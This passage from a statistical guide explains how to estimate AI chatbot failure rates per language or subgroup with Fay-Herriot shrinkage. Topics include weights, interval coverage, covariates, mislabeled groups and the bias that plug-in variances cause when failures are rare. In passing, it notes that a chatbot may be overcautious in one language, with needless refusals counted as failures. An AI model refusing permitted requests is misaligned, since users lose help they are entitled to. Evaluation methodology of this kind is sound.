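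In an audit, overestimating A is usually safer than underestimating it. In the invented audit, the combined estimate for a language with 400 checked cases has a typical error of 1.1 points when the weight is right. Setting A to 2.8 times its true value raises the error to 1.2 points. Setting A to zero raises it to 2.0 points, which is worse than the direct estimate's 1.4. With only 40 cases, the two mistakes increase the error by about the same amount.

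Bayesian methods avoid the problem differently. The analyst chooses a prior, a distribution that describes which values of A are plausible before seeing the data, and then averages γ over the values that remain plausible afterwards. Since A can't be negative, the average γ is above zero. Datta and Ghosh use a flat prior, which treats all positive values of A alike and works as long as m is greater than p + 2. A prior proportional to 1/A may also look neutral, but it puts so much weight near zero that the calculation has no valid answer. With ten languages, the prior is likely to affect the results noticeably, so an auditor should report it and try others.

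### The error of a combined estimate

With β and A known, the mean squared error is γD, which gives a typical error of 1.8 percentage points for 40 cases in the invented audit. Prasad and Rao worked out in 1990 how much the estimation of β and A adds. To a close approximation when there are many groups,

mean squared error = γD + (1 − γ)² x′Var(β)x + D² Var(A) / (A + D)³,

where Var(β) and Var(A) describe how much the estimates of β and A would vary from one audit to another. Both additions shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m, while γD doesn't depend on the number of groups.

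When all groups have the same D, Datta and Ghosh's results give an exact average over the groups for the James-Stein version of the weights:

average mean squared error = γD + (1 − γ)D(p + 2)/m.

The p in the brackets accounts for the uncertainty added by estimating β, and the 2 for the uncertainty added by estimating A. The table below applies the formula to languages with 40 cases each and two coefficients. All rows except the last are in squared percentage points.

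| | 10 languages | 100 languages |
|---|---|---|
| γD | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Cost of estimating β | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Cost of estimating A | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Mean squared error | 9.3 | 3.9 |
| Typical error, in percentage points | 3.1 | 2.0 |

With 100 languages, the auditor gets nearly all of the expected accuracy. With ten, the typical error is 3.1 points instead of 1.8, which is still better than the direct estimate's 4.3. Adding covariates to a ten-language audit can easily increase the error, because each new coefficient adds 1.5 squared points to the mean squared error unless it reduces A enough to offset the increase. As m falls towards p + 2, the gain over the direct estimate disappears.

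Estimating β adds the most error for groups whose covariates are far from the average, because a small error in the regression slope matters more there. Datta and Ghosh's example has 15 southeastern US states, one covariate (an adjusted census income) and, in one version, the same sampling variance for every state. Delaware's covariate was close to the average, and its estimated mean squared error was 62% lower than that of its direct estimate. For Maryland, which had the highest covariate, the reduction was only 21%. In an AI audit, the languages with the least training data may well have similarly extreme covariates, and so smaller reductions in error.

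An auditor also has to estimate the mean squared error, and plugging the estimate of A into γD underestimates it on average. Prasad and Rao correct for this by counting twice the error that comes from estimating A. For Delaware, γD alone would give a typical error of about $390, less than half the figure of about $910 from the full calculation. The direct estimate has a typical error of $1,470.

Even the full formula fails when the estimate of A is zero, because γD is then also zero. In Rubin-Bleuer and You's simulations with 100 groups, the standard formula for REML underestimated the mean squared error by 73% to 79% in runs where this happened, so the stated typical error was about half the true one. In the same runs, the formula they designed for their own method gave estimates between 22% too low and 1.5% too high. Over all runs, it overestimated the mean squared error by 14% to 20%.

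Datta and Ghosh favor the posterior variance, the Bayesian measure of uncertainty, which averages over A instead of relying on a single estimate that may be zero. The US Census Bureau uses it for its small-area income and poverty estimates. Unlike the Prasad-Rao estimate, the posterior variance is larger for groups whose direct estimates are far from the regression prediction. This increase comes only from uncertainty about A and β, so it shrinks as the number of groups grows.

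### Average coverage and coverage for one subgroup

All of these errors are averages over subgroups drawn from the model, most of which lie close to the regression. If β and A are known, the usual 95% interval is the Fay-Herriot estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of γD, which is 3.6 percentage points for a language with 40 cases in the invented audit. Its 95% coverage is also an average over languages drawn from the model. For a particular language, the chance that the interval contains the true rate depends on u, the gap between that rate and the regression.

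Burris and Hoff (2018), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas*, give the exact formula. Writing Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the coverage is

Φ(u√D/A + 1.96/√γ) − Φ(u√D/A − 1.96/√γ).

The table applies it to the invented audit, where the regression estimate is 8%.

| True failure rate | Chance that the 95% interval contains it |
|---|---|
| 8% | nearly 100% |
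| 10% | 99% |
| 12% | 64% |
| 13% | 23% |
| 14% | 4% |
| 20% | practically zero |

Coverage falls so far because the combined estimate's interval is narrow and its center hardly moves with the language's own audit results. If a language's true failure rate is 20%, the auditor would expect 8 failures in 40 cases, but she would have to find at least 23 for the interval to reach 20%. The direct interval is much wider, at 8.4 percentage points on either side, but it contains the true rate 95% of the time for every language if the sampling errors are normal and D is correct.

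Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, notes that the groups with poor coverage are often the ones people worry about most, such as counties where homes have high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. The same is true of an audit meant to find badly served users. Better estimates of β and A don't fix this. Saegusa and colleagues, for example, set the interval's width by simulating many data sets from the fitted model, refitting the model to each one and using the resulting errors. This corrects for the uncertainty in β and A, but every simulated group still comes from the same bell curve.

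If the true rates don't follow a bell curve, even the intervals' average coverage across groups can fall below 95%. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, show that it can be as low as 74%. The worst case arises when γ is small, because the interval then reaches about 1.96√A on either side of the regression, and a distribution with variance A can have up to 1/1.96², or 26%, of the groups just outside that range. They also give a wider interval that keeps average coverage at 95% or more for any distribution, as long as there are enough groups to estimate a few of the distribution's features.

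They also defend average coverage as a goal. They argue that anyone who shrinks estimates has already accepted worse results for some groups in exchange for better results overall, so it is natural to treat the intervals the same way. That argument is reasonable for a summary of all languages together, but it is much less convincing when a reader looks up one language and takes "95%" to be a statement about that language.

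But their other argument is harder to answer. An interval that has to cover each group's true value 95% of the time can't be much shorter than the direct one. If the sampling variances are known, it can be at most about 15% shorter on average. A direct interval splits its 5% risk of missing the true value evenly between the two sides. Burris and Hoff use the other groups' data to predict the true value, then split the 5% unevenly, which makes the interval shorter if the prediction is good. The total risk stays at 5% even if the prediction is terrible, though the interval may then be longer than the direct one.

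In Burris and Hoff's simulations with A at half the sampling variance and no useful covariate or spatial pattern, the direct interval was 3.9 units wide, their interval was 3.4 and the ordinary shrinkage interval was 2.4. The reduction was larger in a survey of household radon, where their intervals were 23% to 26% narrower than the direct ones on average. Many counties in that survey had fewer than five sampled homes, and the sampling variances also had to be estimated, so other counties' data helped more. However, their guarantee requires normally distributed sampling errors, and they left yes-or-no outcomes to future work. An auditor with a handful of failures in 40 cases could expect the guarantee to hold only roughly.

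## Choosing the subgroups and covariates in an audit of an AI system

To build the table that every formula so far starts from, with one row per subgroup, an auditor has to decide which cases to include, what counts as a failure, how to divide the cases into subgroups and which covariates to collect. These decisions determine what θ means, and a bad one can harm the audit more than a bad estimate of A.

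### Population, unit and failure

The population is the full set of cases that the failure rate describes, such as every conversation people had with a chatbot in October. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) treats the population as a fixed list of cases, each belonging to exactly one subgroup. If the developer updates the model in November, the October failure rate may not apply to the updated model.

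An audit's rule for including cases can hide failures. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of face identification, which works only on faces that another system has already detected. An audit limited to detected faces misses everyone the detector failed to find. Similarly, an audit that uses a language detector to select a chatbot's Latvian conversations misses those the detector labeled as Lithuanian.

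The auditor also has to draw the checked cases at random, rather than use cases that users complained about or a filter flagged. Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of non-random sampling on PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated chatbot responses. They made rejected responses about twice as likely as others to enter the sample, then estimated average satisfaction as if the sample were random. Larger samples didn't remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value well under 95% of the time. Shrinkage doesn't fix this, because the Fay-Herriot model assumes that y is unbiased and gives it more weight as the sample grows.

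The unit is what the auditor counts, such as a conversation, a user or a decision such as rejecting a loan application. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. These rates measure how often a subject comes up, but failure rates also depend on the unit. Suppose 900 of a language's 1,000 users have two conversations each a month, and 10% of those conversations fail. The other 100 are experienced users who have 82 conversations each, and 2% of those fail. Then 3.4% of all conversations fail, but the average user's failure rate is 9.2%.

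| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of conversations fail? | 3.4% |
| What failure rate does the average user face? | 9.2% |
| What share of users have at least one failure in the month? | 25% |

The last figure assumes that each user's failures are independent. The first rate suits a developer who wants to know how much bad output the system produces. It is a poor measure of the typical user's experience, because the 100 heavy users account for 82% of the conversations. The third rate suits a harm that matters even if it happens once, such as dangerous medical advice, but it rises with the length of the period, so a monthly figure isn't comparable with a weekly one. For either of the per-user rates, the auditor should sample users rather than conversations. If she samples conversations and several come from the same user, the simple formula for D no longer holds.

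Failure has to mean the same thing in every subgroup. If needless refusals count as failures, for example, a language in which the chatbot is overcautious may go from the lowest failure rate to the highest.

### Candidate covariates

Kawano and colleagues measured how much the choice of covariate matters on a benchmark of 9,324 questions in 34 task types. They estimated the accuracy of phi-4, a Microsoft language model, on each type from about 27 questions. The direct estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and a Fay-Herriot model without covariates barely improved on them. Each row below adds one covariate, averaged by task type.

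| Covariate | Correlation with phi-4's answers, question by question | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Answers of an older mathematics model | 0.31 | 7.8 |
| Answers of an older small general model | 0.33 | 7.2 |
| Share of earlier models that answered correctly | 0.61 | 6.7 |

The two older models predicted phi-4's individual answers about equally well. But one of them, the mathematics model, was good at mathematics and poor at following instructions, so its averages by task type predicted phi-4's averages less well than the other model's did. An auditor should therefore judge a covariate by how well it tracks differences between subgroups.

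**Failure rates from an earlier version** are an obvious choice, since a language that gave the old model trouble will often trouble the new one. The auditor refits β for each audit, so it doesn't matter if an update halves the failure rate everywhere. Uneven updates are the problem. These are the shares of hard test conversations in which GPT-5 fell short of OpenAI's standards before and after an update in 2025, according to its automated evaluations:

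| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health | 73% | 8% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% |

The topic with the lowest failure rate before the update had the highest afterwards. These are topics rather than groups of users, but a developer who fixes the worst languages first could produce the same reversal.

**Language resources**, such as the amount of training text in each language, may predict failures because models learn less from less text. Developers often keep the composition of their training data private, so an outside auditor might use the size of each language's Wikipedia instead. But quantity can be a poor guide to quality. The Cebuano Wikipedia is one of the largest because a bot wrote most of its articles.

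**Input length** may predict failures too. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. In Kawano and colleagues' test on PRISM, adding response length and other facts about the conversation to an automated grader's scores cut the typical error from 2.3 to 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. But length can also be a result of failure. Users who get a bad answer may rephrase the question several times, which makes the conversation longer. If users in another group give up instead, their shorter conversations would make the system seem to fail them less often than it does.

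Audio or image quality can be a misleading covariate because all subgroups share the same β. The model therefore assumes that a noisy recording affects every subgroup equally. Barocas and colleagues point out that poor lighting harms face detection more for people with darker skin. A single coefficient for lighting would predict too few failures for them and too many for everyone else.

**Task mix** is the share of each subgroup's cases that are of a given type, such as medical or legal questions. It helps predict failure rates if the system fails more often on some tasks than others, but one label can cover tasks of very different difficulty. For example, a question about Latvian law is probably harder for a chatbot than one about American law. An auditor may also be tempted to dismiss a gap between subgroups because their task mix differs. If Latvian speakers fare worse because they ask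 more medical questions, their failure rate is still higher, and θ should include those failures. The covariate is used to predict the failure rate, and predicting it well doesn't show what caused it.

Complaint rates are easy to obtain for every group, but they depend on who complains. A complaint rate is the failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that lead to a complaint. If a system fails 8% of the time in one language and 5% of those failures lead to complaints, the complaint rate is 0.4%. It is also 0.4% in a language where the system fails 16% of the time and 2.5% of failures lead to complaints. The regression would make the same prediction for both. Lohr and Ybarra (2002), in *Area-Level Models Using Data from Multiple Surveys*, discuss a similar problem with US police reports, which understate crime and have gaps because agencies report voluntarily. They still consider the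 reports an excellent covariate because the reported rates rise and fall with those from a victim survey. Complaints could be equally useful if the share of failures that lead to a complaint varies much less between groups than the failure rate does.

With few subgroups, an auditor can't use all of these at once, because each extra coefficient adds error of its own.

### Three conditions for a covariate

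The auditor needs a value of the covariate for every subgroup. Markwitz, Moretti and Salvatore (2026), in *A Spatial Fay-Herriot Model*, used the share of hotels with sustainability labels on Booking.com to predict how worried people in Spanish regions are about climate change. They left out Ceuta and Melilla because they had no hotel data there. In an AI audit where the subgroups are languages, those without covariates will often be the ones with the fewest checked cases. *Small area estimation using incomplete auxiliary information* (2026) fills such gaps by estimating the covariate first and then allowing for the error in that estimate.

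Second, the covariate shouldn't come from the same small sample as the direct estimate. Suppose the auditor uses the average length of the 40 conversations she checked. If she drew many long ones by chance, and long conversations fail more often, then the direct estimate and the regression estimate will both be too high, and averaging them won't remove the error. Bell, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Measurement error in small area estimation*, note that this violates a fundamental assumption of the Fay-Herriot model, because the covariate is correlated with the sampling error e. The auditor can easily avoid the problem here by using the average length of every conversation in the population, which a computer can measure.

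The same problem arises if the auditor trains a model on the checked cases to predict failures and uses its average prediction as a covariate. Dagdoug and Haziza (2026), in *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling*, warn that such dependence can bias estimates and invalidate confidence intervals. For related survey estimates, they recommend cross-fitting, which means training the model on one part of the sample and applying it to another.

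Third, the covariate should contain little error. Last year's failure rate often breaks this condition, because it may come from an equally small sample.

### The correction for noisy covariates

Ybarra and Lohr (2008), in *Small area estimation when auxiliary information is measured with error*, propose a correction that changes the weights. Write x̂ for the measured covariate, x for its true value and C for the mean squared error of x̂. With one noisy covariate, the true failure rate differs from the regression estimate by

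u + (x − x̂)β.

If the error in the covariate is independent of u and e, the mean square of this gap is A + β²C instead of A. The best weight on the direct estimate is therefore

γ = (A + β²C) / (A + β²C + D).

With several covariates, C is a matrix and β′Cβ replaces β²C. The mean squared error is again γD, with the new γ, so it can't exceed that of the direct estimate. An auditor who ignores the noise and keeps the old weight, A/(A + D), gets a mean squared error of

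AD/(A + D) + [D/(A + D)]²β²C.

This is larger than D whenever β²C is larger than A + D.

One language in the invented audit has 40 checked cases, with A = 0.0004 and D = 0.00184. The covariate is last year's failure rate, with β = 0.8. Most languages had large samples last year, so the auditor knows β and A well, but this language may not have had a large sample. Its direct estimate has a typical error of 4.3 percentage points.

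| Cases checked last year | Typical error, noise ignored | Corrected γ | Typical error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.22 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 3.4 | 0.46 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 0.74 | 3.7 |

With only ten cases from last year, ignoring the noise is worse than using no regression. The auditor wouldn't notice, because the usual formula would give a typical error of 1.8 points in every row.

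The correction isn't always an improvement. If the covariate is equally noisy for every language, the ordinary fit already accounts for the noise through a flatter slope β and a larger A. Bell and colleagues show that the slope shrinks by a factor of V/(V + C), where V is the variance of the true covariate across groups. If every language had 40 checked cases last year and the true rates had a standard deviation of four points, the ordinary fit would reduce β from 0.8 to 0.37 and raise A from 0.0004 to 0.00095. Its typical error would be 2.5 points, compared with 2.9 for the correction. The ordinary fit does better because its flatter slope discounts extreme covariate values, which are partly noise, while the correction uses each measured value as it stands.

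Bell and colleagues also compared the two approaches using a model of child poverty in US counties. For the counties with the noisiest covariates, the correction's mean squared error was higher than the ordinary model's by about 20% or more. But the ordinary model underestimated its mean squared error in such counties, by more than 40% in the worst cases. Its estimates can also be badly biased for a group whose true covariate is far from average. This bias is a good reason to prefer the correction in an audit meant to find badly served groups, even if it is less accurate on average.

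The correction requires the auditor to know C, and it covers only random error. Markwitz and colleagues extend it to share information between neighboring regions, but they don't expect either version to remove a systematic error. If the complaint form isn't available in Estonian, the Estonian complaint rate will be too low every year, and no value of C describes that error.

### When group membership is uncertain

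The auditor can usually tell what language a conversation is in, but she may not know a user's race, age or gender. Barocas and colleagues describe three sources for this information: people's own reports, official records, and inference from something observable, such as a name or a face. Official records can conflict with how people see themselves. Inference can be wrong, and it raises ethical objections to labeling people. Self-reports avoid some of these problems, but many users may leave the question blank. If those users are also more likely to encounter failures, the failure rate among people who answered will be lower than the rate for the whole group. Reporting the blanks in a separate "unknown" row at least shows how many there are.

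Mistakes in inferred labels put some cases in the wrong group. Suppose the population has 9,000 majority cases with a failure rate of 6% and 1,000 minority cases with a failure rate of 20%. A classifier labels 95% of each group correctly.

| Label | Majority cases | Minority cases | Failures | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 8,550 | 50 | 523 | 6.1% |
| Minority | 450 | 950 | 217 | 15.5% |

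The measured gap shrinks from 14 percentage points to 9.4, although 95% of the labels are right. Nearly a third of the cases labeled "minority" come from the majority, because the majority is much larger. Checking more cases doesn't correct this, because the measured rate converges on the rate for people with that label, not for the group itself. *ℓBISG* (2026) shows this for methods that infer race from surnames and location. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) finds that inferred race can distort an analysis of discrimination even when the labels look accurate for individuals.

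The example assumes that labeling mistakes are unrelated to failures. If they are related, the measured gap can also be too large. Suppose the 450 mislabeled majority cases contain garbled text, which confuses both the classifier and the chatbot, and 30% of them fail. The measured failure rates would then be 23.2% for the minority and 4.8% for the majority. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) identifies this kind of link between labeling mistakes and outcomes as the reason audits with inferred groups can overstate or understate a disparity.

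An auditor can partly correct for mislabeling by asking a random subset of users which group they belong to. Their answers show how the labels mix the groups. If the labeling mistakes are unrelated to failures, she can then solve for the true rates. In the example, the measured 15.5% is 0.68 times the minority rate plus 0.32 times the majority rate, and the other label gives a second equation. The solved rates are noisier than the measured ones, so D has to be larger as well.

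### Overlapping subgroups

The model assumes that sampling errors are independent across subgroups. "Women" and "women over 80" break this assumption because they share cases. In the diabetes data, 620 of the 2,689 women are over 80, so an unlucky draw with too many failures among those 620 would make both direct estimates too high. If the two subgroups have equal failure rates, the correlation between their sampling errors is √(620/2,689), or 0.48. The regression would count the same failures twice, and both the estimate of A and the stated errors could be wrong.

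The solution is to fit the model to groups that don't overlap, such as the 32 combinations of gender, age and race. Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting broad groups as well as combined ones, and the auditor can still do so. For women as a whole, the auditor can average the estimates for the 16 combinations for women, weighting each by its share of all women in the population. The uncertainty of this average has to reflect that the 16 errors are not independent, because the estimates all depend on the same β and A. For a group as large as 2,689, it is simpler to report the direct estimate. The two figures for women will differ slightly, and statisticians often rescale the small-group estimates so that their weighted average matches the direct estimate, which is called benchmarking.

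## What it means to assume known sampling variances, and why rare failures break it

The Fay-Herriot model treats each subgroup's sampling variance D as known without error. This is often a reasonable approximation in large government surveys, but it works much less well in AI audits. Failures there are rare, and checkers record each case only as a failure or not, so the usual estimate of D comes from the same few failures as the direct estimate y.

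### Where a "known" variance comes from

In official statistics, a "known" variance is one that statisticians compute before they fit the model and then treat as exact. Kawano, Parker and Li (2026), in *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation*, acknowledge that this is unusual, because most statistical methods must estimate variances along with everything else. Survey statisticians can compute the variances first because they know how the survey selected its respondents. With that and the respondents' answers, they can compute each area's D without assuming anything about how the true values differ between areas. One common method is to recompute the estimate many times, leaving out a different part of the sample each time, and see how much it changes.

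The computed variance is still an estimate, and it is noisy when an area has few respondents. Agencies therefore usually smooth the variances before they fit the model, as Savitsky and Gershunskaya explain. *On improving the estimates of the sampling variances via Global-Local priors* (Watakajaturaphon and Fúquene-Patiño, 2026) describes a typical method, which is to regress the logarithm of the estimated variance on the logarithm of the sample size across all areas, then replace each area's estimate with the fitted value. Fay and Herriot did something similar in 1979 when they set D = 9/N, which depends on a place's population but not on the incomes of the people sampled there.

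Researchers disagree about how much harm the remaining error does. Kawano and colleagues consider survey variance estimates generally reliable, but the 2015 paper *Bayesian Estimators for Small Area Models Shrinking Both Means and Variances* warns that estimated variances introduce substantial errors into the final estimates.

The harm from treating estimated sampling variances as known seems to depend on the sample size. *Sampling distributions for complex design variance estimators in a Fay-Herriot model* (McGovern, Fuglstad and Wakefield, 2026) reports simulated surveys of 300 areas of Kenya, with an average of about 57 people sampled per area. The estimated variances were too low on average, and the standard model's 90% intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Both problems shrank when the simulated survey visited five times as many places. The simulated outcome was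 continuous, modeled on children's height for their age, which is an easier case than yes-or-no failures.

### What a wrong D does

The sampling variance D affects the weight on the direct estimate, the estimate of A and the reported error. In the invented audit, halving or doubling D for one language matters little if the auditor has the right A, which is 0.0004. The true D for a language with 40 checked cases is 0.00184 if its failure rate is near 8%. If she uses half that value, the weight γ rises from 0.18 to 0.30, so the combined estimate includes more sampling error. She would report a typical error of 1.7 percentage points, when the actual figure is 1.9. If she doubles D instead, γ falls to 0.10, and the reported and actual errors are both about 1.9.

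The damage becomes serious as D approaches zero. At D = 0, γ is 1 and the combined estimate equals the direct estimate, which has a typical error of 4.3 points, but the reported error, the square root of γD, is zero.

Mistakes that affect every language in the same direction are more harmful because they also change the estimate of A, which comes from the scatter that D doesn't account for. The table shows the result when every language has 40 cases and there are enough languages to measure the total scatter precisely. Errors are in percentage points.

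| D used for every language | Estimate of A | γ | Reported typical error | Actual typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true value | 0.00132 | 0.59 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 20% too small | 0.00077 | 0.34 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Correct | 0.00040 | 0.18 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 20% too large | 0.00003 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Twice the true value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

When D is too small, the auditor mistakes sampling error for real differences between languages and shrinks the estimates too little. She shrinks them too much when D is too large, because she treats real differences as sampling error. Overestimating D has a large effect here because D is more than four times A, so a 20% error in D is nearly as large as A. Rounding D up as a precaution would produce nearly identical estimates for every language and a reported error less than a third of the actual one.

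### Why yes-or-no failures are different

The true sampling variance of a failure rate is θ(1 − θ)/n, so it depends on the unknown rate θ that the auditor is trying to estimate. The usual solution is to substitute the direct estimate y, which gives y(1 − y)/n. The mean of this variance estimate is the true variance multiplied by 1 − 1/n, so with 40 cases it is only 2.5% too low on average.

The plug-in variance varies a lot from sample to sample. With 40 cases, it is typically off by about 49% when the failure rate is 8%, compared with about 23% for the estimated variance of a normally distributed measurement. To reduce the error to 20%, an auditor would need about 240 cases at an 8% failure rate and about 760 at 3%, and few small subgroups have samples that large.

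The errors in the plug-in variance are also linked to the errors in y. In a sample of normally distributed measurements, the mean and the variance are independent, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this isn't true of yes-or-no results. If a sample happens to contain too few failures, both y and y(1 − y)/n are too low, so the estimate looks most precise when it is furthest below the truth.

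Calculating D from the regression estimate of 8% has avoided this problem so far in the invented audit. The next table compares that approach with the plug-in variance for a language with 40 checked cases. γ is 0.18 in every row when D comes from the regression.

| Failures in 40 cases | Direct estimate | Fay-Herriot estimate, D from the regression | γ with plug-in D | Fay-Herriot estimate, plug-in D |
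|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.6% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 7.0% | 0.40 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% | 0.25 | 7.2% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 7.9% | 0.19 | 7.9% |
| 6 | 15.0% | 9.3% | 0.11 | 8.8% |
| 12 | 30.0% | 11.9% | 0.07 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 15.5% | 0.06 | 10.5% |

The plug-in variance gives too much weight to low failure counts and too little to high ones, and both errors lower the final estimate. The estimate for a language with one failure stays close to its low direct estimate, while the estimate for a language with 20 failures discounts most of the evidence that the system serves that language badly.

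The derivation of γ relies on the weight w not depending on chance, but the plug-in variance makes w depend on the failure count, which is partly chance. If the auditor knew the true failure rates, she would be right to give less weight to the direct estimate for a language with a 50% rate than for one with an 8% rate, because its sampling variance is larger. But she sees only the counts. The sampling error e enters the combined estimate multiplied by w. If w is fixed, this product averages to zero. With the plug-in variance, w is largest when e is most negative, so the product is negative on average and the estimate is too low. For a language whose true failure rate is exactly the predicted 8%, the plug-in estimates average about 7.5% over repeated samples.

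### The effect on the regression

Plug-in variances also distort the regression, which weights each subgroup in proportion to 1/(A + D). Suppose an auditor checks 50 cases in each of two groups and finds 2 failures in one and 6 in the other. The combined failure rate is 8%. The plug-in variances are 0.00077 and 0.00211. If A is zero, the group with fewer failures gets 2.75 times the weight of the other, despite the equal sample sizes, which lowers the weighted average to 6.1%. A positive A makes the weights more equal, but with A = 0.0004 the average is still only 6.5%.

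Some analysts model the log odds of failure instead of the rate. *Toward a Principled Workflow for Prevalence Mapping Using Household Survey Data* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recommends this for health surveys. It still distorts the estimate, but in the opposite direction. For a simple random sample, the estimated variance of the log odds is 1/(ny(1 − y)), so the group with fewer failures now appears less precise. In the same example, weighting the log odds by the inverse of these variances and converting the result back to a rate gives 9.0%.

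In an audit with several groups, the estimate of A changes too. The table below repeats the earlier six-language audit, which had no covariates. The last two rows show the results if the auditor had found no failures in language 2.

| Failures in language 2 | Source of D | Weighted average | Estimate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 40 | 8% rate for every language | 7.9% | 0.00056 |
| 2 in 40 | Plug-in | 7.3% | 0.00044 |
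| 0 in 40 | 8% rate for every language | 7.5% | 0.0013 |
| 0 in 40 | Plug-in | 6.3% | 0.0019 |

Language 2 had no failures, so its plug-in variance is zero. The regression therefore treats its 40 cases as a perfect measurement and gives them more weight than the 400 cases in language 5 or language 6. This pulls the average down for every language. It also raises A, because the model counts the whole gap between 0% and the average as a real difference rather than sampling error.

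### Samples with no failures

If a system fails 3% of the time in some language and the auditor checks 30 cases, 40% of such samples will contain no failures. The Fay-Herriot model is meant to help most with small samples like these, but when a sample has no failures, using the plug-in variance gives an estimated failure rate of 0% for that language, with a reported error of zero.

Health surveys show how often this happens with real data. In *Automatic Variance Adjustment for Small Area Estimation*, Wakefield, Jiang and Wu (2026) set out to estimate how common wasting, or low weight for height, was among young children in Zambia's 115 districts. The national rate was 4.2%, and in 24 districts the survey data gave no variance estimate. Dong and colleagues mapped a more common outcome in Kenya, at least four antenatal visits during pregnancy, which 66% of pregnant women had. The variance estimate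 was missing, zero or close to zero in 12 of 300 areas. The two surveys also differed in other ways, but a rare outcome makes samples with no positive cases much more likely, and most failures an auditor looks for are rare.

Dropping the languages with no failures creates the opposite bias. If a language has a true failure rate of 3%, samples of 30 that contain at least one failure have an average observed rate of 5%. The remaining languages would therefore make the system look worse than it is, and the report would omit many of the languages where it works best.

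A zero variance can also make a check of the model misleading. The data-thinning method that Kawano and colleagues study uses random noise to split each direct estimate into two independent parts. The analyst fits the model to one part and tests its predictions on the other. The amount of noise depends on D, and if the analyst's D is too small, the two parts are positively correlated. If D is zero, the method adds no noise, so after rescaling both parts equal the original estimate. For a language with no failures, the raw 0% would predict the test data perfectly. The raw figure would therefore score better than the shrunken one in the languages where the raw figure is least trustworthy.

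### The normal approximation in small AI evaluations

The Fay-Herriot model also assumes that the sampling error is normally distributed. The central limit theorem justifies this assumption when the sample is large, because the average of many independent results is approximately normal. The approximation is poor when the sample is small and failures are rare.

Bowyer and colleagues tested the approximation on simulated language model evaluations with 3 to 100 questions, drawing each model's true accuracy uniformly between 0% and 100%. They calculated the usual 95% interval, y plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of y(1 − y)/n. Even with 100 questions, these intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. On a real test of tool use with 20 questions, some intervals had zero width, and others extended below 0% or above 100%. With 40 cases, the interval extends below zero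 when there are one, two or three failures.

An average over all accuracies makes the method look better than it is for rare failures, so the following table gives exact figures for particular failure rates. One column uses the plug-in variance, and another uses the true variance, which an auditor wouldn't know.

| True failure rate | Checked cases | Chance of finding no failures | Coverage of 95% interval, true variance | Coverage of 95% interval, plug-in variance |
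|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 67% | 94% | 33% |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 92% | 63% |
| 3% | 40 | 30% | 97% | 70% |
| 3% | 100 | 5% | 97% | 80% |
| 8% | 40 | 4% | 96% | 84% |
| 8% | 100 | less than 0.1% | 96% | 90% |

Wakefield and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Andersson that gives two reasons why these intervals fail in small samples. The distribution of y is skewed, and the estimate and its standard error depend on each other. The table suggests that almost all of the lost coverage here comes from the second problem, because the variance is estimated from the same failures as the rate. With the true variance, coverage stays close to 95% even though the distribution is far from normal.

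When the intervals miss, they also tend to be too low, which is the error that matters most in an audit. With 40 cases and a true failure rate of 8%, the plug-in interval lies entirely below the true rate in 16% of samples and entirely above it in only 0.4%.

The derivation of the best weight uses only means and variances, so the Fay-Herriot estimate can still work well with skewed data if the auditor has a good value for D. Its intervals are less reliable because they assume a bell curve.

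Two standard corrections for small samples don't solve the problem. The first replaces 1.96 with a larger number from Student's t distribution to allow for uncertainty in the variance. This correction assumes the variance estimate is independent of the mean, and it can't widen an interval whose standard error is zero. When Bowyer and colleagues used it to compare two models, coverage improved, but with the smallest samples the intervals were more than 100 percentage points wide.

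The second is the bootstrap, which estimates the variance by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data. If the original 40 cases contain no failures, neither will any of the new samples, and the estimated variance is also zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested many methods on simulated evaluations with up to 100 cases. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow almost everywhere, and when two systems answered the same yes-or-no questions, no bootstrap method reached the stated coverage even with 100 cases.

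Auditors are likely to encounter the plug-in variance in published results. According to Bowyer and colleagues, several recent works on language model evaluation recommend or use it, including Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. Arawjo adds that existing guidance is mostly written for large benchmarks, where the normal approximation does little harm. If an evaluation reports a standard error for each language, squaring it to get D would bring all of these problems into the Fay-Herriot model. The number of checked cases is more useful, because the auditor can combine it with a failure rate estimated from many languages to calculate a D that doesn't depend on chance in one language's sample.

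## Repeated users, unequal sampling and grading errors

The formula θ(1 − θ)/n can be wrong even with a good estimate of θ, because it assumes a simple random sample of unrelated cases, all graded correctly. A real audit sample may contain several conversations from the same user, or extra cases that a filter flagged, and the graders will make some mistakes. Some of these problems change D, and others add errors that D doesn't measure.

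### Several conversations from one user

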